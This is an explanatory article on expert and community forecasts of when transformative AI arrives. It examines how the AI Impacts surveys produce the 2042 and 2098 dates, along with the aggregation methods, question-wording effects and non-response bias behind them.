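# Expert and community forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

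## What a forecast of AI's arrival date says

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nobody could name the day such a change arrived, so forecasters predict a narrower event instead. Often that event is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though each forecast defines it differently.

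Forecasts in 2026 range from about 2028 to 2098. AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts give even odds that, by 2042, machines will be able to do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the same survey, researchers who answered a question about every occupation gave 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, put one version of AGI at 2028 and a more demanding one at 2032. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gives 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, gives dates around 2028 to 2030 for an earlier milestone.

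Some of that seventy-year spread is disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, reach very different conclusions. But a good part of the spread comes from comparing forecasts of different events and reducing each forecast to a single year.

### A curve, and one year on it

A full forecast gives, for each year, the probability that transformative AI will have arrived by then. These probabilities form a curve called the cumulative distribution, written F(t), which is the probability that the arrival date T falls at or before t. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2036. The chance of arrival between two dates is the difference between the curve's values at those dates. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

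Two invented forecasters show how much the median date leaves out.

| Chance that the event has happened by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 25% |
| 2035 | 15% | 37% |
| 2042 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 97% | 62% |
| 2100 | 99% | 75% |

A newspaper would report both forecasts as "2042", their shared median. But the chance of arrival by 2030 is more than ten times as high in B as in A, and B also has a one-in-four chance that the event does not happen this century, compared with almost none in A. The median can also differ from the most likely year. B's most likely years are the next few, because its curve rises by about six percentage points a year until 2030 and by less than one a year after 2042. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date, because their curve levels off below 50%.

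*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the AI Impacts surveys turn each respondent's answers into a probability curve. Each respondent supplies three points. Half the respondents are asked how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half are asked in how many years it will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to the three points, but the respondent never sees that curve. Both formats are meant to measure the same belief, but they produce different answers. In 2023, the median answer was 20 years among respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, while the median answer was 30% among those asked how likely it was within 20 years.

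Adamczewski urges writers not to quote the median year alone. He pools the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations and summarizes the result as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also wants readers to see how much respondents disagree. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. A single curve can't show this disagreement, because it can rise slowly either when each respondent is unsure or when confident respondents contradict one another.

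The conditions attached to a forecast can also move its date a long way. The headline date in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* assumed that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents did not have to allow for a war that would halt research. If someone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is only 35%.

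### Which event

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often conflate. A capability exists when one system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. In American manufacturing, electricity's productivity gains came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch), so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

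Both of AI Impacts' long-range questions are about feasibility. The 2098 date is for full automation of labor (FAOL), which AI Impacts counts as reached once machines "could be built" that would do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Nobody has to have built the machines or lost a job to them. Sarma and colleagues write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment, but the definition does not. Both definitions do include cost, so a robot that cleaned hotel rooms perfectly at five times a cleaner's wage would satisfy neither.

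Definitions also differ on whether AI must be able to do physical tasks. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. The AI Futures Project has used a definition under which AI must match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is stricter than HLMI in requiring AI to match the best professionals, but looser in leaving out physical tasks. HLMI itself has two meanings in the literature. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can carry out *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* person, which is much less than every task.

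Tests are convenient for forecasters because they have a date and a pass mark, but a pass may reveal little about whether the system can hold down a job. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test, in which people converse by text and guess whether their partner is human, took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, a Czech news report from EuroZprávy.cz, recounts how a group of scholars writing in *Nature* used this result, among others, to argue that AGI is already here. They object that almost no human would meet common definitions of AGI. Their argument is plausible if AGI requires breadth and reasonable depth, but it has no bearing on when machines will be able to do every job more cheaply than people.

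A poll from October 2026 shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, and 22.3% said AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so two thirds of the sample thought it had already arrived or would by about 2031. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the poll's definition of AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The definition doesn't include physical work or a comparison of costs, and each respondent had to decide how wide "a wide range" is. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the poll, also treats the split over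 whether AGI exists as a sign that researchers have not agreed on what the word means.

The poll is weak evidence. The 22.3% who said that AGI exists were only 23 people. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the true share might be 14% or 30%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that 2,778 researchers answered. The Cybernews answers are also odd, because only 20 respondents (19.4%) thought that current methods are enough to reach AGI, so at least three people said that AGI exists without agreeing that today's methods can produce it.

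### Who answers, and how many answers become one

The dates come from four kinds of source, including surveys of researchers. These surveys reach many people who know the technology but have no particular record as forecasters. Their answers also change considerably with the wording of the questions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own survey recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates".

Anyone can make forecasts on open sites such as Metaculus. Users can revise a forecast on the day a new model comes out, and the sites score forecasts for accuracy. But every question needs written conditions that decide when it has come true (resolution criteria), and "AGI has arrived" is too vague to be one. Sarma and colleagues argue that the need for checkable criteria leads to narrower definitions, that narrower definitions are easier to meet, and that the sites' dates are therefore probably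 earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

Selected panels are smaller, and their organisers choose members for their expertise or, in the case of superforecasters, for an outstanding record on short-range forecasting questions. Repeated forecasts from the same members can show people changing their minds, whereas two surveys of different people may differ because different people answered.

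Model-based forecasts calculate a date from measured trends, such as the growth of computing power. A major advantage is that critics can see each assumption and change it, but the date is only as reliable as those assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's widely cited 2020 model compared the computation needed to train an AI with estimates of the computation the human brain performs, and gave a median date of around 2050. Later analysts who used newer trend data in similar models got central estimates of around 2030.

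Unless a forecast comes from one person's model, it combines many people's forecasts, and the rule for combining them (the aggregation) affects the date. Suppose three people give 5%, 20% and 80% for the same year. The mean is 35% and the median is 20%. If the most confident of the three moves from 80% to 99%, the mean rises to 41% and the median doesn't change. Suppose the same three people give 30%, 90% and 99% for a later year. The mean is then 73% and the median is 90%, because the one low forecast pulls the mean down. So the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, which makes the timing look more certain.

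Adamczewski found this pattern in the 2023 survey data. AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year and reports when the average crosses 50%, which gave 2047 for all tasks and 2110 for all occupations. Adamczewski pooled the two questions, used medians instead of means, and got 2073 from the same respondents. Because he also pooled the questions, the switch to medians alone does not account for the gap. He rates the numerical effect of the switch as high but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

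Another rule averages the odds (the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence) by multiplying the odds from n forecasts together and taking the nth root. For 5%, 20% and 80%, it gives about 27%. It gives extreme views more weight than the mean does, which is attractive if the people who hold them have good reasons. Adamczewski could not apply it to the survey because so many of the fitted curves were at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% makes the result zero.

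### Keeping score

A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so one dry day does not show that 70% was wrong.

A forecaster needs more than calibration to be useful. Someone who gives the long-run average every day will be well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell one day from another. Scoring rules therefore reward sharpness too. The best known, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is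 q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

None of this can yet be done for a forecast of a 50% chance by 2042, which can't be scored until the end of that year unless the event happens sooner. Forecasts for earlier dates can be scored sooner, so forecaster A's 2% and forecaster B's 25% will both get a score at the end of 2030. If the event has not happened by then, A will have the better score, 0.0004 against B's 0.0625. But B also thought this outcome was more likely, and a single result cannot show whether 25% was too high. AGI, on any one definition, arrives at most once, so there will never be a hundred such cases to count.

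Forecasters do have a record on other questions, most of them settled within months or a few years. Metaculus's combined forecasts have been well calibrated on these. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill necessarily carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate over the dangers of AI.

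## The AI Impacts surveys and the 2042 date

The 2042 date comes from answers AI researchers gave in December 2024, which AI Impacts published 21 months later, in September 2026. The delay matters more than it would for most opinion surveys because the answer to the same question had moved from 2047 to 2042 in the fourteen months before December 2024.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She has kept the questions almost identical, so the series is more informative than any one of its dates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* mistakenly describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

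### From the invitation to the question

AI Impacts invites researchers based on their publications. According to Portfolio, it sent the 2024 invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues. Five are conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), which is where most machine learning research is published, and one is a journal, JMLR. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and had 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

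That last step removed 472 replies, almost a quarter of the total. Some of the 19,874 addresses presumably also belonged to people invited by mistake, so the response rate among genuine authors could be slightly above or below 10%.

AI Impacts deliberately keeps the survey invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts writes to each author individually, announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents about $50. Before launch, the team has test respondents think aloud while taking the survey to learn how they interpret each question.

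The survey software assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so far fewer people answer each of them than take the survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) bases its high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) date on answers from 1,714 of its 2,778 respondents. Because the assignment is random, the smaller sample makes the date noisier but does not bias it.

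The HLMI question covers "every task", but respondents are to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member. The question also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents are to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

It is unclear whether this assumption also rules out a treaty that halts the training of large models, because some respondents would call that a major negative disruption to science and others would not. A respondent who expects governments to stop AI research in the 2030s could therefore give an early or late date, depending on how they read the assumption. Either way, a forecast without the assumption should be somewhat later than 2042.

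### From three answers to a curve

The median answers from 2023 show how a respondent's three answers become a curve. Researchers who were asked to supply years gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. These are three separate medians, so perhaps no one gave exactly this set, but they can serve as a typical respondent's answers.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. It gives no chance to dates before the survey, which is what one wants here, and it has a long tail to the right. The probability density at t years from the survey is

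f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where k is the shape, θ is the scale in years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape decides how it begins: with k above 1, the chance of arrival in any given year starts near zero, climbs to a peak and then falls away.

For the typical respondent, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years come close.

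| | 10% likely in | 50% likely in | 90% likely in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reply, 2023 | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Fitted gamma curve | 4.9 years | 20.0 years | 52.8 years |

The fit is approximate, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Between the points, the curve implies probabilities the respondent never gave, such as about 24% within ten years and about 81% within forty. It also implies a most likely year, at the curve's peak. For a gamma curve, the peak is at (k − 1)θ, which here is 8.5 years from the survey, or early 2032, while the median is 2043.

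The method is less reliable for sceptics. For example, someone might give HLMI a 2.5% chance within 10 years, 5% within 20 and 10% within 40. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 380 years fits these answers almost perfectly, but its median is 263 years away, in 2286, far beyond the period the respondent gave estimates for. The respondent may believe that HLMI will never happen, but the method cannot represent that belief because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

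The choice of curve hardly affects the HLMI date, which was 24 years away in the 2023 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 survey. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave them for 10, 20 and 40 years, so for them the curve only fills a gap between two of their own answers. The choice matters far more for the occupations question, whose date is 74 years away, well outside that range. Adamczewski treats both fitting a curve to each reply and combining the replies as steps that require judgement calls.

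### From many curves to one date

AI Impacts then averages the curves year by year to find the 50% date. This example uses three invented respondents, whose gamma curves all have a shape of 1.5 and whose median dates are 8, 20 and 80 years away.

| Years from the survey | Median of 8 years | Median of 20 years | Median of 80 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 10% | 1% | 14% |
| 10 | 60% | 24% | 4% | 29% |
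| 20 | 88% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 40 | 99% | 81% | 24% | 68% |

The average probability reaches 50% just after year 20. If the most sceptical respondent's median moves from 80 years to 200, that date moves only about two years later, because their probability at year 20 was low and can't fall below zero. The average of the three medians, by contrast, rises from 36 years to 76. A good reason to average probabilities is that the result is fairly robust to a few very large answers.

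The average curve is also flatter than the typical respondent's. In the example, the middle respondent gives an 81% chance of arrival within forty years, while the average probability is 68%.

In 2023 the average forecast reached a 50% probability at 24 years, while the median respondent asked directly for a year gave 20 years. The average is later partly because AI Impacts combines answers to both question formats, and researchers asked for probabilities gave later forecasts.

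### How the date moved

| Answers given in | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2022 survey's result is reported as either 2059 or 2060. AI Impacts first published it as 37 years, which counted from 2022 gives 2059, and Portfolio uses that figure in its account of the latest results. In the paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues put the new date thirteen years before the old one, which makes the old one 2060. Both dates describe the same answers, and the one-year difference is unimportant and most likely due to rounding or a small change in the analysis.

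Portfolio correctly sums up the series as a fall in the time remaining from 45 years to 18 over eight years, but this makes the change of opinion look larger than it was. Eight years of that 27-year fall are just the time that passed between the surveys. The other 19 come from revised forecasts, and nearly all of that revision came after the 2022 survey.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the median date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier, but the date by which respondents gave it a 10% chance moved two years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the 2016 survey, reports a 10% chance within nine years, or by 2025. In 2023 the 10% date was 2027. The gap between the 10% and 50% dates therefore shrank from 36 years to 20. Researchers in 2016 already thought HLMI might arrive within a decade. The change by 2023 was mostly in their view of the decades after that,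 which they had previously expected to pass without HLMI.

The thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023 may partly reflect a change in AI Impacts' sample. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML only, and in 2023 it added the other four venues. If authors at the new venues had always expected HLMI sooner, the date would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

By a rough calculation, that difference would have to be about 26 years. Suppose that half of the 2023 respondents came from the new venues, and that NeurIPS and ICML authors still held to 2060. If both groups' curves rise at about the same rate, the combined date is roughly halfway between the two groups' dates, so a combined date of 2047 would require the newcomers' date to be about 2034. Such a large gap is hard to believe, because ICLR, one of the added venues, covers much the same field as NeurIPS and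 ICML, and many researchers publish at all three.

The wider sample may account for some of the thirteen-year drop, but most of it is probably a real change of view. AI Impacts got similar answers on existential risk before and after it added the venues, though people could agree on risk while disagreeing on dates. The 2024 survey is stronger evidence, because it used the same six venues as the 2023 survey and the date still fell by five years. An obvious possible cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

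The later five-year drop seems larger than chance alone would produce, even though answers vary enormously from person to person. If the standard deviation of the probabilities for a given year is about 35 percentage points, and the same share of respondents got the HLMI question in 2024 as in 2023 (about 975 people), then chance could shift the average by nearly three points between the surveys. Near its middle, the average curve probably rises by one or two points a year, so luck in who received the question could account for one and a half to three years of the drop. This calculation doesn't cover differences in the kinds of people who may have replied to each survey.

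### The 90% who did not reply

Most criticism of these surveys concerns the people who did not respond. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, one commenter worried about non-response bias and questioned whether the survey was worth its cost, estimating that payments to respondents alone came to about $138,000. They suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent about $100. The same money would then have paid for about 1,400 replies, a response rate of 35%.

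Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply how large the bias might be. A little algebra helps. Let r be the response rate, A the average probability that respondents give for some year, and B the average that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone on the list is rA + (1 − r)B, so the error from listening only to respondents is

(1 − r)(A − B)

With a response rate of 10%, if respondents give a 50% chance by 2042 and non-respondents would have given 40%, the error is nine percentage points. The 50% date for the whole list would then be something like five to nine years later than 2042. If non-respondents would have given the same answer as respondents, there is no error, however few people replied. The error depends much more on this difference of opinion than on the fall in the response rate from 15% to 10%. For the same ten-point difference, that fall raises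 the error only from 8.5 points to 9.

Grace defended the survey in the AI Impacts FAQ in October 2025. On the response rate, she cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median of 26% across 199 surveys, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. By that standard, 15% was respectable and the 2024 rate of 10% is ordinary. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, since other surveys of this size may be biased too.

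Her evidence about people who began the survey is much stronger. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most-skipped ordinary question was about how many years it would take until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and 90% of the people who saw it still answered. Researchers did not give up in large numbers when they reached the forecasting questions, so that version of the objection fails.

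In 2023, AI Impacts looked up demographic details for a large number of people who had not replied to its survey, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had replied at similar rates. Women were among the exceptions, taking part at about 66% of the overall rate. But they made up only about one in ten of the researchers invited, so even if their average probability for 2047 differed from the men's by 20 points, equal participation would have moved the overall average by less than one point.

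Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expected HLMI earlier. In the 2016 survey, Asian respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while North Americans gave it an even chance within 74 years. Correcting for the lower response rate would therefore make the forecast date earlier. If people who studied in Asia were 40% of those invited and gave a probability 20 points higher than everyone else, equal participation would raise the average probability by about 1.3 points and move the date about a year earlier.

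So the groups that AI Impacts could identify don't distort the date much, but the comparison can't rule out bias within those groups. Two men with degrees from the same university may differ in how much they care about the future of AI, and this could easily affect both whether they reply and what date they give.

Grace's other arguments mostly concern the survey's findings on risk, and they don't all apply to the dates. The clearest example is the vague invitation, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Researchers who think talk of extinction is silly could not tell from this that the survey would ask about it, but those who think the same of human-level AI could reasonably have guessed that it would come up. Grace also reports that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, but their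 dates could still have differed.

She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and they tend to expect HLMI early. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a group of forecasters with views common in that community, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. But she reports that only 10.3% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If all of them gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2047, removing them would lower the average from 50% to about 47% and move the date two or three years later. The safety community's participation therefore can't explain why the date came forward from 2060.

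There is very little direct evidence about why people don't take the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why, and twelve of the many thousands who had declined used it. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as helping the case for slowing AI down. Twelve volunteers can't represent everyone else, and Grace doesn't claim they do. She accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. This is close to the commenter's proposal, and it would be a better test than any comparison of demographics because it would bring in some of the people whose opinions are missing.

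### Who was never on the list

Even a perfect response rate would not settle whether authors at six academic venues are the right people to ask. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Someone who thought in 2015 that machine learning was a dead end had less reason to make a career of it, so was less likely to be publishing papers in 2023. This selection effect would tend to make the date too early, and paying people more to reply would not correct it.

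Having few respondents from the leading AI companies probably has the opposite effect. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks its sample gives too little weight to researchers at these companies, because in recent years the companies have published less and less at the venues it draws on.

Company researchers' views seem to differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviews can't provide a date for each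 group, but they suggest that the survey's date would be earlier if it included more company researchers.

How much earlier the date would be depends on what the survey is for. If every researcher counts equally, the effect is small. Suppose company researchers should make up an extra 5% of the sample, and they would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 while everyone else gives it 50%. The average would rise by 1.5 points, and the date would move about a year earlier.

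The objection is strong only if these researchers' opinions deserve more weight than their numbers alone would give them. They may, because they work with systems that outsiders have not seen and know what their employers plan to build next. But their careers, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress, and people who doubt that AI will soon be transformative are less likely to join a company founded on the belief that it will. Grace's FAQ does not address this objection, and a higher response rate from the same six venues would not settle it.

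## Why the same survey also gives 2098

In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about every occupation as well as every task. The forecast date was 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and wording may contribute.

The two definitions are very close. Grace and colleagues count high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as reached once machines working without human help can beat people at every task, on both quality and cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to jobs and arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". Both questions include the same instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

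If the answers were consistent, the date for all occupations could not be the later one. Suppose machines can do every task in 2042. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, such as reading a scan, cutting, stopping a bleed and explaining the result to a family. Deciding which of these to do next is also a task. So machines that can do every task can do the surgeon's job, and everyone else's. The reverse doesn't hold, because machines might manage every paid job and still fail at something nobody pays for. For any year t, then,

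P(all occupations by t) ≥ P(all tasks by t)

In 2023 the researchers' average forecasts broke this rule by a wide margin. They put the chance that machines could do every task by 2047 at 50%, but the chance that machines could do the work of every occupation by 2051 at only about 20%.

### The occupations date since 2016

| Answers given in | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap in years |
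|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The occupations date has changed much more than the tasks date. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the tasks date hardly moved. It then moved 48 years earlier in a single year.

These jumps look smaller as changes in probability. Adamczewski reran AI Impacts' calculation on the 2023 answers and found that the average chance of full automation of labor rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year. (AI Impacts' own figure is 2116, but the six-year difference amounts to only about three points.) The average chance for all tasks rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years. If every respondent gave probabilities five points higher, the 50% date would come about three years earlier for all tasks and ten or more years earlier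 for full automation of labor.

Chance could account for much of the rise between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, 774 of the 2,778 respondents answered the occupations question. If the share was similar in earlier rounds, only about 100 people answered it in 2016 and about 200 in 2022. The answers vary so widely that chance alone could easily shift the average by four percentage points. That would move the forecast date by at least eight years, and by more where the curve is flatter.

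The fall in 2023 is harder to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who answered in years, after trimming the most extreme answers, and found that a difference this large would occur only about one time in 200 if nothing had changed.

The gap narrowed from 69 years to 56 even though researchers seem to have become more confident about both events by a similar amount. At the average slopes of the 2023 curves, the latest falls of 5 and 18 years both correspond to a rise of about nine percentage points. The same rise moves the date by fewer years on the steeper curve, so the narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are becoming more consistent.

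### What could explain the gap

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the two groups did not differ systematically. Because no one answered both questions, the gap does not show individual researchers contradicting themselves.

The curve fitting did not cause the gap either, because the gap already appears in the raw answers. Adamczewski reports the following median answers from 2023.

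| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Grace and colleagues list some other possible causes but write that they do not know which is right, and they report no experiment that distinguishes between these causes.

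One possible explanation is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those asked about occupations had to allow for wars and collapses. This could explain part of the gap but almost certainly not most of it. If researchers otherwise saw the two events as equivalent, they would have to put the chance of such a disruption by 2051 at 60% or more to lower their probability for all occupations by that year from 50% to 20% (40% × 50% = 20%). It would be strange if the average researcher thought a catastrophe for science was that likely by mid-century, though an individual researcher could.

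The earlier questions are a more promising explanation. Before AI Impacts asked about all occupations, it asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable and predict when that would happen. Someone who has just answered "kindergarten teacher" and "120 years" can hardly then give 30 years for all occupations. Respondents who got the tasks question had no such reminder, and many may not have thought about the hardest cases.

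Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction. The word "occupation" brings to mind licences, unions and employers, and "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Even Sarma and colleagues, who study these forecasts professionally, read the occupations question as requiring deployment, so a researcher answering it in the middle of a long questionnaire could easily do the same.

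The word "task" may have misled people in the other direction. Machine learning researchers often use it to mean a narrow, well-defined problem with a score, such as translating a sentence. AI Impacts uses it in much the same way elsewhere in the survey, for 39 milestones that include folding laundry and writing a Python program. Respondents who read it this way might picture AI passing a very long list of tests, and consider this easier than running a hospital ward. Grace and colleagues allow for something like this, saying that participants may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions make them.

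Another question in the survey gives some indirect evidence that researchers don't expect people to keep their jobs for decades after AI can do every task. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that AI will be *vastly* better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 60%. That condition is harder to meet than full automation of labor, except that it leaves out cost. Researchers who expected a lag of about 70 years between all tasks and all occupations should have given a much lower number. When the question starts from HLMI, they seem to expect AI to master the professions fairly soon afterward.

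The two explanations point to different dates. If respondents confused feasibility with adoption, the occupations date is too late and 2042 better summarizes what they believe. If the list of jobs made them think of obstacles that the other group overlooked, the occupations answers are more considered and 2042 is too early.

AI Impacts could test this fairly easily by showing the list of jobs to a random half of the people who get the tasks question, and leaving it out for a random half of those who get the occupations question. It could vary the assumption about scientific disruption in the same way. However, this would leave fewer answers to compare with earlier rounds. AI Impacts may also already have some evidence, because its 2022 questionnaire included optional boxes after the occupations question for comments on how respondents had interpreted it and which considerations had mattered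 to them (AI Impacts, 2022).

### A year or a probability

The second wording effect is a difference, within each question, between the answers of respondents asked for years (the fixed-probabilities format) and those asked for probabilities (the fixed-years format). Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey.

For all tasks, the people asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. The other group's median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. If the two formats measured the same belief, the median chance within 20 years would have been 50%. Half of the group would have put the 50% date within 20 years, and so given a chance of at least 50% by then, while the other half would have given less.

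The fitted curves show the same doubling. Grace and colleagues found that respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked for probabilities. The 2047 date combines the two groups. Asking only for years would have produced a date of about 2040, and asking only for probabilities would have produced about 2057.

One possible reason is that the probability format makes scepticism easier to express. Someone who thinks HLMI will never happen can write 0% in all three boxes, but has to invent a year when asked when it becomes 90% likely. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years for all tasks and about 784,000 years for all occupations, so some respondents clearly entered extremely large numbers.

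That can't be the whole reason, because Adamczewski found the same effect in the answers about retail salespeople, a job that hardly anyone thinks is safe from automation forever. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 was 50%. Among those asked for years, about 85% put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. The first group gave a median probability of 90% for 2073, so it generally expected automation too, but later.

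People who see 10, 20 and 40 years printed beside the boxes may take these as a sensible range and spread their probabilities across it. AI Impacts could test this by offering 5, 10 and 20 years to some respondents.

Grace and colleagues found the format effect in every round they analysed (2016, 2022 and 2023), and they report it for milestone forecasts generally. It therefore distorts comparisons over time very little, as long as the mix of formats stays the same. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The effect matters much more for the date itself, because switching formats moves the 2023 date for HLMI by 17 years, more than the date moved between 2022 and 2023 as researchers' opinions changed.

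### One curve from both questions

Adamczewski's date of 2073 is an attempt to get one answer out of all this. He made three changes to AI Impacts' calculation.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

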